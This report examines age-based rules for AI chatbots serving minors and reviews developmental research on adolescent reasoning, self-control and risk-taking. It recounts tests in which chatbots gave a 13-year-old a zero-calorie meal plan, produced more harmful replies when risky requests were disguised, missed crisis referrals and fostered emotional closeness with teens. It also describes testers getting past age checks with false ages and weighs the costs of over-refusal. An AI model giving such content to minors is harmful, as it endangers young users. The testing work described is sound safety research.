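# What developmental science and differing legal ages imply for how AI assistants treat young users

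## What does it mean for an assistant to treat users differently by age?

Many users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used an AI chatbot. (The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families.) Some companies have their assistants answer teenagers differently from adults, and say they base the difference on developmental science, the study of how thinking, emotion and self-control change as people grow up. Legal ages complicate this because the same assistant serves many countries, whose laws differ on what young people may decide and at what age.

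Suppose a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old each ask an assistant how to lose weight fast. The assistant could give them different facts. A general figure for cutting calories may suit the adult but be wrong for the 15-year-old, who is still growing. In a study led by Ayşe Betül Bilen of Istanbul Atlas University, chatbots' diet plans for teenagers contained far fewer calories than a dietitian would recommend, according to TheHub.news. AI Directory puts the typical shortfall at about 700 calories a day. Giving the teenager a different number doesn't restrict them; it is like a pharmacist adjusting a dose for age.

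Tone could differ too. The assistant might use plainer words with the 15-year-old, ask what prompted the question, and avoid encouraging the goal. It might refer both users to a doctor, and the teenager to a parent or school nurse as well. Or it might write a strict meal plan for the adult but refuse to write one for the teenager. An assistant can do any of these without the others, and evidence for correcting the calorie figure doesn't necessarily support refusing the meal plan.

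Becca Caddy asked ChatGPT much the same question in August 2026 and concluded, in TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT if I should get Botox*, that teenagers need their own version. ChatGPT had just gained a teen version, but it has not worked reliably. In a December 2026 study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ChatGPT gave a zero-calorie meal plan to an account set up as a 13-year-old's, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). Harmful responses rose to 82% when the researchers disguised risky requests. The meal plan failure is only partly about age, because a zero-calorie plan is also dangerous for a 30-year-old.

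In this report, an *age line* is an age at which a rule changes, whether a law or a company sets it. An *age tier* is a band of ages for which an assistant follows one set of rules. A *minor* is a person under 18, unless a named law says otherwise. The *age of majority* is the age at which the law treats a person as an adult for most purposes. It is 18 in most countries but higher or lower in others, so a company may treat an 18-year-old as an adult where the law does not yet. *Age assurance* is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, such as asking for a birth date, checking an identity document, or using software to estimate age from behaviour.

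A company then has roughly three policies to choose from. It can exclude minors, put all teenagers in one tier, or divide young users into several tiers, so that a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old are treated differently from each other.

### Excluding minors

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, restricts its consumer app to people aged 18 and over. This gives the company a single age limit to enforce and lets it design for adults, but the limit is only as effective as the age check. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied on users to report their own age. In January and February 2026, the organization's testers easily opened accounts by giving false ages, then posed as users aged 13 to 17.

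The testers found something like an unofficial teen tier. Claude often asked for the user's age before discussing mental health, relationships or sex, and when testers dodged the question it treated them as teenagers. It did this inconsistently, and it did not carry the assumption into a new chat. The reviewers thought the most responsible course was to end the conversation when there was substantial evidence that the user was a teenager, which Claude did not do. That recommendation is hard to accept, because ending the chat with a 15-year-old in trouble would also cut off the crisis support that the same reviewers praised, including the option to call or text 988, the American crisis line, from inside the app. The reviewers are more convincing when they observe that Claude's answers, designed for adults, were often too complex or too detailed for a teenager, since a company that assumes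 it has no young users has little reason to write for them.

Exclusion is also limited to the company's own app. Anthropic sells access to its models to other firms, some of which serve children, so a 15-year-old who is barred from Claude may use the same model in a tutoring product. Anthropic says organisations serving minors should add safety measures, and suggests age verification, content filtering, monitoring and guidance for young users. They must comply with child-safety and privacy law, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in the United States, and say publicly that they do. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts), audits organisations periodically, and can suspend an account that keeps breaking the rules. It leaves most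 of the work to the outside firm, reasoning that the firm knows its own users best. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise publishes teen safety policies for outside developers to adopt.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users of any age to request methods of food restriction, purging or compensatory exercise, or to generate sexually explicit content. Anthropic can apply these rules without finding out who is asking. But the rules also restrict adults, few of whom have a legitimate use for instructions in purging, though plenty might want to write an explicit scene in a novel. Where the policy refers to minors, in its section on child safety, it defines them as people under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", which is one way to deal with conflicting laws.

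### One tier for teenagers

ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, as eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports, and the same rules apply to everyone from 13 to 17. OpenAI published these rules in December 2025 as the Under-18 Principles, an addition to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) gives four commitments. The model should put teen safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals. It should promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources. It should treat teens like teens, which OpenAI explains as neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults. And it should be transparent, by setting clear expectations. OpenAI also lists the higher-risk areas in which the model should take extra care:

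- self-harm and suicide
- romantic or sexualised roleplay
- graphic or explicit content
- dangerous activities and substances
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour

The question about losing weight fast clearly belongs to this list. OpenAI describes stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to seek trusted help offline, with emergency services reserved for imminent risk, so extra care does not have to mean refusal. The commitments to safety and to not being condescending will conflict in conversations like this one. The wording gives safety priority but doesn't specify how serious a risk must be to justify withholding an answer from a 17-year-old.

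OpenAI says the principles are grounded in developmental science, but its announcement cites no particular studies. It says the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, reviewed an early draft, while eWeek describes the guidelines as a collaboration between the two. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, supplied a statement urging developers to take developmentally appropriate precautions and be more protective of younger users, and asking trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI. The statement does not endorse 18 as the cutoff, and its call for more protection at younger ages fits poorly with a single tier for ages 13 to 17.

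OpenAI's *Model Spec* implements the tier by ranking instructions. "Root" rules are fixed for every user. "System" rules rank below them, and OpenAI can vary these with characteristics of the user, including age, but outside developers and users cannot override them. OpenAI's software can mark a conversation as one in which the Under-18 Principles apply. The system is designed so that a 15-year-old cannot then switch the principles off by telling the model to ignore them, but they may not apply if the 15-year-old's account passes for an adult's.

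In August 2026 OpenAI gathered its teen rules and features into ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of ChatGPT with no separate app or model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are placed in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. Much of what it added concerns schoolwork. Reminders steer a teenager who seems to be shortcutting an assignment towards Study Mode, an existing feature that gives hints and questions instead of answers. New Study Hours let a teenager or parent make Study Mode the default at set times. OpenAI also added a caution before a teenager uploads a sensitive image and alerts about eating disorders for parents who have linked their account to their child's. Linked parents can also manage some settings, so two 15-year-olds using ChatGPT for Teens may still get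 somewhat different assistants.

Companies can also protect young users with age-based features that don't change an assistant's answers or withhold information. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults on its video app, Sora, cannot start direct messages with teenagers, and infinite scroll is off by default for teen accounts.

The August rules on romance and feelings go well beyond those of December. The December version, as CDO Magazine reported it, had the model avoid immersive romantic roleplay with teenagers. Now ChatGPT should not use any romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The updated under-18 section of the Model Spec is more specific. According to the passages that the Youth AI Safety Institute quotes, the model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a user under 18, imply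 that it has a body or physical presence, or claim to be sentient. It also should not enable first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it is neither graphic nor explicit.

These rules cover a good deal of ordinary conversation. "I missed you today" would break them, though it isn't sexual. Read literally, the ban on violent roleplay would also cover a sword fight in a fantasy adventure, where the case for protecting a 17-year-old seems much weaker than it does for romance. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcome the idea of a distinct experience for minors but see a tension in this one. Teenagers can still make ChatGPT's style warmer and more enthusiastic, which may affect them emotionally however the model describes itself.

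Their institute later tested the product by running more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, with the same prompts and kinds of account each time, and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen mode, even when the tester gave an age of 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. These are serious failures to apply the rules, but they don't show whether the rules would be the right ones if ChatGPT followed them.

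Another objection is that age-based rules leave adults less protected. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful and knows how to make it less so. He has a point about some of the rules. It is hard to see why an assistant should be free to encourage emotional dependence in a lonely 30-year-old. The objection is weaker for limits on explicit content, because adults can reasonably choose to see it. A company that sets different rules by age should justify them to both adults and teenagers.

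### Several tiers

One argument for dividing teenagers into more than one age tier is that they change a lot between 13 and 17. According to a news story carried by MarketBeat, Common Sense Media's research found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. If so, the same confident answer about dieting is riskier for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old, and a single tier will be too loose for the younger user or too strict for the older one. But every extra tier adds an age cutoff that the company has to justify, and it requires the company to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is much harder than telling a child from a middle-aged adult.

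Google comes closest to this model among the large companies, at least for the youngest users. In mid-2026 Common Sense Media listed "Gemini Under 13" as a separate product, rated High risk, so Google has a tier for children below ChatGPT's minimum age. Meta's published measures look more like a single tier for minors. In 2025, after criticism, the company said it would train its chatbots to avoid sexual flirtation and descriptions of self-harm with minors, and would keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual roleplay. It also deleted passages from its internal standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Meta called the first of these steps temporary and said further controls would follow, but Common Sense Media still rated Meta AI "Unacceptable" in mid-2026. The choice of policy may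 matter less than one would hope. *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all failed to recognise and respond properly to mental health conditions common among young people.

### Two questions

Anyone setting one of these policies has to decide which differences in treatment the research on adolescents justifies. The research might support giving a 15-year-old different calorie figures than an adult and keeping a chatbot from professing affection for her, but not refusing to explain how dieting works. It might also show that a person's judgement doesn't change abruptly at 18.

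The other question is whose legal ages count. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* asks European policymakers to adopt the company's general approach by requiring age assurance and under-18 safety policies from AI providers. But countries already set their own ages for majority, for consenting to medical treatment, for consenting to the use of personal data, for sexual consent and, increasingly, for using a chatbot at all, and those ages conflict. A teenager may need to know the age of sexual consent, and it bears on keeping her safe, but it never permits an assistant to behave romantically or sexually towards a minor. For the other ages, a company must decide whether the assistant should follow the law where the user lives, apply one age everywhere, as Anthropic's definition of a minor does, or combine the two.

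## When do young people reason and control themselves like adults?

Psychologists usually answer with two ages, because they separate two abilities. *Cognitive capacity* is the ability to reason, remember and weigh options in calm conditions. *Psychosocial maturity* is the ability to restrain oneself, resist pressure and consider the future when emotions or other people intrude. A 15-year-old might compare two diets sensibly when she is calm, then skip meals for two days because a classmate mocked her. People make *calm decisions* (what researchers call "cold" cognition) when they have time and feel little emotion, and *heated decisions* ("hot" cognition) under arousal, time pressure or social pressure.

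Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. In *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, they concluded that cognitive capacity reaches adult levels at about 16 and psychosocial maturity some time after 18. They call the difference a *maturity gap*. If they are right, a single age line at 18 is late for calm decisions and early for heated ones. But the evidence for 16 is much firmer than the evidence for any particular age after 18, partly because of the tests used.

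### What the tests measure

The cognitive score combined three short tests. In the backward digit span test, a person repeats a string of digits in reverse order and is scored on the longest string they get right, up to eight digits. A working-memory test measures how accurately they can hold a few items in mind for a moment. In the verbal fluency test, they produce as many words as they can in one minute. These tests measure the memory and attention that reasoning depends on, rather than reasoning in the everyday sense. A 16-year-old with an adult score can therefore probably follow an argument about the risks of a diet as well as an adult can, but may know less about diets.

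The psychosocial score combined four measures. The first was a questionnaire on resistance to peer influence. The second, delay discounting, offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Someone who would accept $600 today instead of $1,000 in a year discounts the future more heavily than someone who would accept no less than $900 today. The third was a version of the Iowa gambling task, a card game that measures how well players learn to avoid decks that lose money over time. The fourth was the Tower of London, a puzzle in which players move balls between pegs in as few moves as possible. Icenogle and colleagues scored the time before the first move, because impulsive people tend to start before they have a plan.

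Participants took these tests of hot cognition in calm conditions, working individually on a computer in a two-hour session, with no friends watching and little at stake. A teenager who waits for an imaginary $1,000 may behave differently in an argument at midnight, so the scores could easily understate how much adolescents and adults differ in heated decisions. They could also overstate the difference, because a person who is short of money has a good reason to take the smaller sum now, whatever their age. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, a systematic review from 2025, raises a similar problem with using questionnaires about drinking, drugs and sex to measure self-control, since adolescents may choose these things deliberately and go to some lengths to get them.

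### The eleven-country study

The researchers used flyers, newspaper advertisements and word of mouth to recruit 5,404 people in cities in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. Icenogle and colleagues report that the published analysis covers 5,227 of them. Because legal ages differ between countries, participants under 18 needed a parent's permission everywhere except Sweden, where those over 15 could decide for themselves.

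Cognitive scores climbed steeply from age 10 to about 16 and changed little afterwards. Ten of the eleven countries, all except Jordan, showed this pattern, though scores in China, Colombia, India and Thailand rose a little again towards 30.

Psychosocial scores, by contrast, rose in a straight line from age 10 to 30 in the full sample. This supports the claim that people are still maturing at 18, but it also shows them still maturing at 22 and 27, with no change in the trend at 18. Because the scores had not leveled off by 30, it is difficult to define an adult level from them.

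The pattern also differed between countries. In seven, psychosocial maturity followed a straight line with age, as it did in the full sample. In the United States scores rose through the teens and levelled off in the twenties, while in Colombia they rose until the mid-twenties and then fell. In Jordan and Kenya the researchers found no significant relation between age and psychosocial maturity. They had expected some variation, because societies differ in how much self-restraint they expect of young people and how early. The differences could also arise because the tests work less well in some countries than in others. Icenogle and colleagues checked whether the peer-influence questionnaire worked the same way in every country, and found that it did after they dropped three items. The check they describe did not cover the gambling and delay tasks.

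Based on these results, they propose two legal age boundaries, perhaps 16 for decisions that time pressure, emotional arousal and coercion are unlikely to distort, and "18 or older" for decisions that these pressures might distort. The lower boundary seems to fit agreeing to a planned medical treatment after discussing it with a doctor. They add that developmental science should inform legal ages without dictating them, and that setting different ages for different purposes fits the science better than a single age of majority.

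Only the lower boundary corresponds to a bend in the data, and the "or older" in the upper one covers everything from 18 to 30. The proposal also sorts decisions by the situation in which people make them, which is harder for an assistant than for a legislature. A legislature can make a decision calmer by requiring a waiting period or a meeting with a doctor. A 15-year-old who asks an assistant how to lose weight fast might be doing homework or might be crying, and may type the same words in both cases.

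Icenogle (2018) was more cautious in *Coming of Age*, her dissertation based on the same data. She reported many deviations from the general pattern. In some countries self-regulation, her term there for roughly the same thing as psychosocial maturity, reached adult levels at the same age as cognitive capacity or earlier. She endorsed separate boundaries "at least in the U.S." and said it was unclear whether and how the results should inform policy elsewhere. In the abstract of the 2019 article, she and her co-authors recommend the boundaries without that restriction. A company that writes one set of rules for many countries should take the restriction seriously, at least for the upper boundary.

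### Sixteen or twenty?

The eleven-country study was partly a replication of a 2009 study by Steinberg and colleagues, which reported the same order of development in the United States. It reused some of the earlier tasks, and its American participants again reached adult levels of cognitive capacity at about 16 and continued to mature in self-regulation beyond 18. The repeated result supports the finding, but Laurence Steinberg is an author of both studies, and a replication by a different team would be stronger evidence.

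In *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The datasets included 23 measures of *executive function*, the skills people use to hold information in mind, suppress automatic responses, switch between tasks and plan. Performance improved quickly from age 10 to 15 and more slowly from 15 to 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

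This differs only slightly from the figure of 16. Between 10 and 15, accuracy improved by about 0.14 standard deviations a year. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.) Between 18 and 20 it improved by 0.023 a year, a change too small to detect without a very large sample. More than 95% of the total improvement in accuracy, and nearly all of the improvement in speed, came before 18. In both studies, improvement levels off in the later teens, and the age at which a researcher says it has stopped depends on the number of people tested and the choice of tasks. A careful summary would be that calm reasoning is close to adult at 16 and fully adult by 20.

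Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues deliberately used emotionally neutral tasks, so their results don't show when young people reach psychosocial maturity. They also note that their samples come only from the United States.

Their results do raise the question of where to draw the line between the two abilities. They count suppressing an impulse and planning ahead as executive function, and find both mature by 20. Icenogle and colleagues count the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires those same skills, as a psychosocial measure. *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) uses the puzzle to test executive function, but scores how many problems people solve perfectly instead of how long they pause. It also describes a 2018 analysis by Steinberg and colleagues, again of 11 countries, that combined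 the Tower of London with self-reported planning and the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells. Scores on this combination levelled off between 23 and 26. So researchers using overlapping tests have found that development ends at 18 to 20, at 23 to 26, or not before 30, depending on which measures they combined. The maturity gap is probably real in some form, but its width depends partly on how psychologists build their scores.

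*Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, a study of Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18, reports that suppressing responses and switching between tasks were separate skills in early adolescence but merged into one from about 15. If that is right, the same test may measure somewhat different things at 13 and at 17. This is unsettled, because Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found one general ability behind most of their tasks and no systematic sign that its importance changed with age.

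Another weakness of the studies by Icenogle and by Steinberg is that they are cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers tested each person once and compared people of different ages. A 12-year-old and a 28-year-old differ in more than age, since they went to school in different decades and may be more or less used to computers. Following the same people for years avoids this problem. Folker and colleagues did so with 1,093 people in seven countries, testing them at about 10, 14, 17 and 21. Average scores rose steadily up to 17 on all three tasks. After that, improvement slowed on the Stroop and working-memory tasks but not on the Tower of London. The slowdown is less certain than the earlier rise because the last round of testing took place during the pandemic, when some sites could not take part and some participants tested themselves at home. It does fit what Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues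 found.

The long-term evidence on self-control is more mixed. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* followed a cohort of well over a thousand young people from age 11 to 20. Their average self-regulation, on scores that ran from 2 to 8, fell from 6.05 at 11 to 5.26 at 15, and had recovered only to 5.61 by 20. The eleven-country study, by contrast, found a steady rise. Perhaps 11-year-olds score higher because their parents still decide most things, which leaves them less to resist. Whatever the reason, the drop suggests that a 15-year-old may handle some heated decisions worse than a younger child would.

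### Why a brain scan does not supply an age

*Searching for Signatures of Brain Maturity* (Somerville, 2016) argues that neuroscientists first need to settle what they mean by a mature brain, given how often people now cite brain research in debates about youth policy. Many people have heard that the brain matures at 25. If it did, that age could be used in place of results from memory tests and card games. Leah Somerville, a Harvard neuroscientist, sometimes speaks to judges, and The New York Times' *You're an Adult. Your Brain, Not So Much* reports that the first question she gets is often when the brain is finished, and that she finds her own answer unsatisfying.

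A brain has many measurable properties, and they level off or change direction at very different ages. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) used scans of the brain's wiring in people aged from birth to 90 to calculate 12 measures of how the network is organised. Other studies have tracked myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, including *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers*, which examined it in the brain's outer layer.

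| Property of the brain | Approximate age | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total volume reaches its adult size | 10 | The New York Times |
| Division of the network into a dense core and a sparse edge is strongest | 20 | Mousley and colleagues |
| Connections across the whole network are most efficient | 29 | Mousley and colleagues |
| The network is least divided into separate modules | 31 | Mousley and colleagues |
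| A scan marker of myelin in the outer layer becomes stable | 37 | *Waves of Maturation and Senescence* |

Someone could defend an age of majority of 10 or of 37 by choosing the right scan. None of these properties settles at 25. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues note that prominent theories of behaviour had executive function reaching adult levels between 20 and 25, but that most studies had never tested for a plateau there. Their own tests found one earlier.

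Mousley and colleagues also combined their measures to look for ages at which the overall direction of change shifts. They found four turning points, near 9, 32, 66 and 83, and labelled the period from 9 to 32 "adolescence". The study measured brain wiring and did not test anyone's judgement, so it doesn't show that people are immature until 32. The period is also too broad to serve as an age tier, since it would group nine-year-olds with 31-year-olds. Mousley and colleagues say that the passage to adulthood depends on culture and history as well as biology, and they limit the claim about 32 to Western countries because the scans come from Britain and the United States.

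The ages are also less certain than they look. The team identified them by making 968 simplified maps of the data with different settings and counting which ages came up most often. Age 9 came up 241 times and age 32 came up 97 times. They report that the results depend somewhat on the type of curve they fitted. Each person contributed only one scan, so this study also has the problem of comparing different generations.

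Even a perfectly reliable turning point in brain wiring would not justify an age line without evidence that people below that age decide worse because their wiring is unfinished. For calm decisions, the behavioural evidence suggests otherwise, since people in their twenties already perform at adult levels on executive tasks while their wiring keeps changing for another decade. In remarks published by Medical Xpress (2016), Somerville says that the brain is constantly changing, though more subtly than in childhood and adolescence, and that the idea of maturity therefore "can't be static". Scans can help explain a difference in behaviour that has already been found, but they can't show that the difference exists.

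### How much people of one age differ

The findings so far are averages, but an age cutoff applies to individuals. Icenogle and colleagues found that a curve relating psychosocial maturity to age accounted for 9% of the variation in scores among people aged 10 to 30 (R-squared = .09). The rest came from other factors, including temperament, upbringing, mood on the day and measurement error.

For cognitive capacity the reported figure is .92, from the same kind of calculation but with a curve in place of a straight line. Taken literally, it means that people of the same age barely differ in cognitive capacity, which is very hard to believe. On the working-memory test that Folker and colleagues used, the average rose from 6.13 out of 8 at age 10 to 7.14 at age 17, while the standard deviation within each age was between 1 and 1.4, so age accounts for roughly a tenth of the differences. Combining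 three tests would raise that share, but hardly to nine tenths. The .92 may describe how well the curve fits the average score at each age, or it may be a mistake. In either case, it would not show that age predicts how well a particular teenager reasons.

Scores at different ages overlap. On the Tower of London, Folker and colleagues' participants averaged 2.12 at age 14 and 2.50 at age 21, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.77. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random 14-year-old would outscore a random 21-year-old about 35% of the time. Self-control scores overlap even more. In the cohort whose scores dipped in the mid-teens, the averages at 15 and 20 differ by 0.35 and the standard deviations are above 1.1, so a random 15-year-old would outscore a random 20-year-old about 40% of the time.

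Some of this overlap comes from measurement error, because short tests measure people badly. A sharp 21-year-old who is tired can score below a mediocre 14-year-old. Age is more closely linked to performance when the measurements are better. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children aged 11 to 18 and combined several tests of impulse control, risky decisions and emotional processing. The researchers could use the results to estimate a child's age to within about ten months, with a correlation of 0.71 between estimated and real age. That is a much stronger link than .09 suggests, although a correlation of 0.71 still accounts for only half of the variation. The sample is also small and covers the years when change is fastest. Age is a fair guide to whether someone is more like a typical 11-year-old or a typical 17-year-old, but a poor guide to how a 16-year-old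 differs from a 20-year-old.

Test scores can differ as much between places as between ages. Folker and colleagues' growth estimates put 17-year-olds in Kisumu, Kenya, at about 6.8 on the working-memory test and 10-year-olds in Rome and Naples at about 6.7. Differences in schooling and familiarity with computer tests are more likely explanations than differences in maturity, and the samples do not represent their countries. The Kenyan group also improved faster than any other on two of the three tasks but barely changed on the Stroop, and the researchers found no consistent pattern by country or national income. A company that used such scores to set a different age tier for each country would mostly be measuring something other than maturity.

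Bodies also mature at different rates, which affects some abilities differently from others. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* compared adolescents of the same age whose skeletons were more or less developed. Those with more mature skeletons had better working memory and faster processing, while verbal ability was linked to chronological age. In the cognitive maturity study, however, boys who were further through puberty had weaker impulse control and took more risks than other boys their age. An early-developing 14-year-old boy might therefore have a better memory than his classmates but less restraint. This is still a guess, because the two studies used different participants and different measures of physical development.

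## Why do adolescents take risks, and does a chatbot bring out the same weaknesses?

The maturity gap describes the order in which two abilities develop, but it doesn't explain why teenagers take risks. Psychologists disagree about why, and the answer affects what an AI assistant should do. If a 15-year-old knows that crash diets are dangerous but starts one on impulse, repeating the dangers will do little. If she starts one because she has no experience of what such diets do to people, she may need the facts.

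### Two systems on different timetables

The best-known explanation is the *dual systems model*, which Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013) defend in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*. The first of its two systems processes rewards and lies mainly in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Shortly after puberty, the pathways in this system that use dopamine, a chemical messenger, change more than at any other time. Teenagers then respond more strongly than children or adults to rewards such as money, excitement and admiration.

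A separate control system, in other parts of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes, supports planning and restraint. It develops slowly and is among the last parts of the brain to mature. Risk-taking therefore rises for some years, while adolescents are strongly drawn to rewards and their restraint is still developing. It falls again in adulthood as the attraction to rewards weakens and control improves.

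Questionnaire results fit this account fairly well. In a large study of people aged 10 to 30, sensation seeking (the appetite for new and exciting experiences) peaked in mid-adolescence, while impulse control rose steadily. Strang and colleagues don't regard the reward system as a defect. The same sensitivity to reward might lead one teenager to try drugs and another to work harder at school.

The timing of the peak is less settled. According to *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, the model implies that people are most vulnerable from 14 to 17. *The dual systems model* (Shulman, Smith and colleagues, 2016), a review of the later evidence, puts the peak of reward sensitivity in the late teens and finds that control improves into the early twenties. Neither estimate makes 13 the most dangerous age, so a company that wants to protect 13-year-olds more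 than 17-year-olds needs some other reason, such as inexperience.

### Exploration and inexperience

In *Arrested development?*, Pfeifer and Allen (2012) criticised the model as intuitive but too simple to fit newer evidence on the brain. According to Strang and colleagues' summary, they objected that few studies had compared brain development and real-world behaviour in the same people. They also argued that activity in the reward system sometimes accompanied healthy functioning, that activity in the control system sometimes accompanied problems, and that brains developed in more complicated ways than the model described.

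Strang and colleagues largely concede that the model lacks direct tests, and blame small samples. Even if brain activity and behaviour had a strong correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 60 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it at a strict threshold, and most developmental scanning studies had fewer than 40 in each age group. "Untested is not the same as inaccurate", they write. That is fair, but it also means nobody should claim that brain scans have proved the model. They also argue that weaker or stronger activity in control regions can indicate immaturity, depending on the task. This may be true, but it makes the model harder to refute.

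Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017) go further in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*. They accept that adolescence brings risks but deny that a lack of control explains most of them. They separate three kinds of risk-taking, which change differently with age:

- Acting without thinking peaks in adolescence, but mainly in a minority who already had poor self-control as children and often still have it as adults.
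- Taking risks with known odds declines steadily from childhood. A typical test offers a choice between $2 for certain and an even chance of $4 or nothing.
- Taking risks with unknown odds may peak in adolescence. In one experiment, adults disliked unknown odds so much that they settled for far smaller expected winnings than adolescents did.

Romer and colleagues think that a taste for risks with unknown odds helps young people gain the experience they lack. Teenagers who seek more excitement tend to have better working memory, so this taste doesn't seem to come from weak control. Among Philadelphia teenagers whom one of the researchers has followed, those who used drugs increasingly often between ages 13 and 15 were much more likely to be impulsive than sensation-seeking.

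They also point out that much of the harm from risk-taking comes after the teens. In the United States, gonorrhoea and chlamydia are most common between 20 and 24, and the share of driving deaths involving alcohol peaks between 21 and 34, when self-control is supposedly near its best. Shulman and colleagues reply that young adults simply have more opportunities to take risks. That is plausible, since a 22-year-old can legally buy alcohol and drive, but it means that access matters as well as maturity. Romer and colleagues also cite a direct test, which scanned the brains of 33 people three times each and found no relation between the mismatch in brain growth and reported risk-taking. With so few people, the study could have missed anything short of a strong relation.

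Their case is strongest on information. In an American survey that has run since 1975, teenagers used alcohol, cigarettes and marijuana less in years when they thought these drugs were more dangerous, with correlations of −0.83, −0.80 and −0.63. These correlations are between yearly averages and don't show that the belief caused the change. Teenagers who see few people smoking may conclude that smoking is dangerous. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that teenagers ignore what they hear about risk.

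An assistant that answers accurately can tell adolescents about risks they would otherwise have to guess. If it refuses to discuss a drug with a 16-year-old, she may not learn the odds of harm, and adolescents seem most willing to experiment when the odds are unknown. This is an inference from gambling tasks and probably holds less well for the impulsive minority, but it is a reason not to assume that refusing is the safe option.

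### Are teenagers more reckless than children?

If reward sensitivity peaks in adolescence, teenagers should take more risks than both adults and children. Ivy Defoe and colleagues tested this in a 2015 meta-analysis, which combined many laboratory studies. *Heightened adolescent risk-taking?*, a review that builds on the meta-analysis, reports that adolescents took more risks than adults but about as many as children. When the task let people opt out of the gamble, adolescents took fewer risks than children. Scientific American's *Teenagers are no more risk taking than children* reports one result that fits the dual systems model better. Adolescents, but not adults, took more risks when they could see the outcome immediately.

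*Age Patterns in Risk Taking Across the World* (Duell et al., 2018) found results closer to what the model predicts. Risk-taking rose and then fell with age, and was generally highest in late adolescence. Health-related risk-taking peaked latest. The tendency to take risks followed a similar age pattern in most places, but real-life risk-taking varied more between countries. The researchers concluded that the link between age and risk-taking depends on culture and on how risk-taking is measured. This may also be why their results differ from those of the meta-analysis.

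In the laboratory, 11- to 13-year-olds take more risks than 14- to 19-year-olds, but outside it older teenagers take more. In *Is the Peer Presence Effect … only Present in Males?*, Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019) suggest that this is because older teenagers have more chances to take risks. A laboratory gives everyone the same chances, and a chatbot is more like a laboratory than a car or a bar, since an 11-year-old with a phone can often open the same app as a 17-year-old. If this explanation applies to chatbots, the youngest users may be at greater risk with them than statistics on crashes and drinking suggest.

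### What friends do to a decision

Dual systems theorists think friends make risks more tempting because company is itself a reward. *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (Gardner and Steinberg, 2005) tested whether peers increase risk taking among 306 people in three age groups: 13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or over. People in each group were randomly assigned to complete two questionnaires and a risk-taking task either alone or with two others of the same age. On the task, the youngest group took about twice as many risks with peers as alone, the middle group took about 50% more, and the oldest group took no more.

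These effects are large, but later research has found much smaller ones. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis of 53 research reports with more than 5,000 participants, put the average effect at 0.16 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a teenager watched by peers would take more risks than an unwatched one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if peers had no effect. The results varied so much that peers probably make teenagers more cautious in some settings. In *Explore with Me*, for example, peer observation reduced risk-taking but increased exploration.

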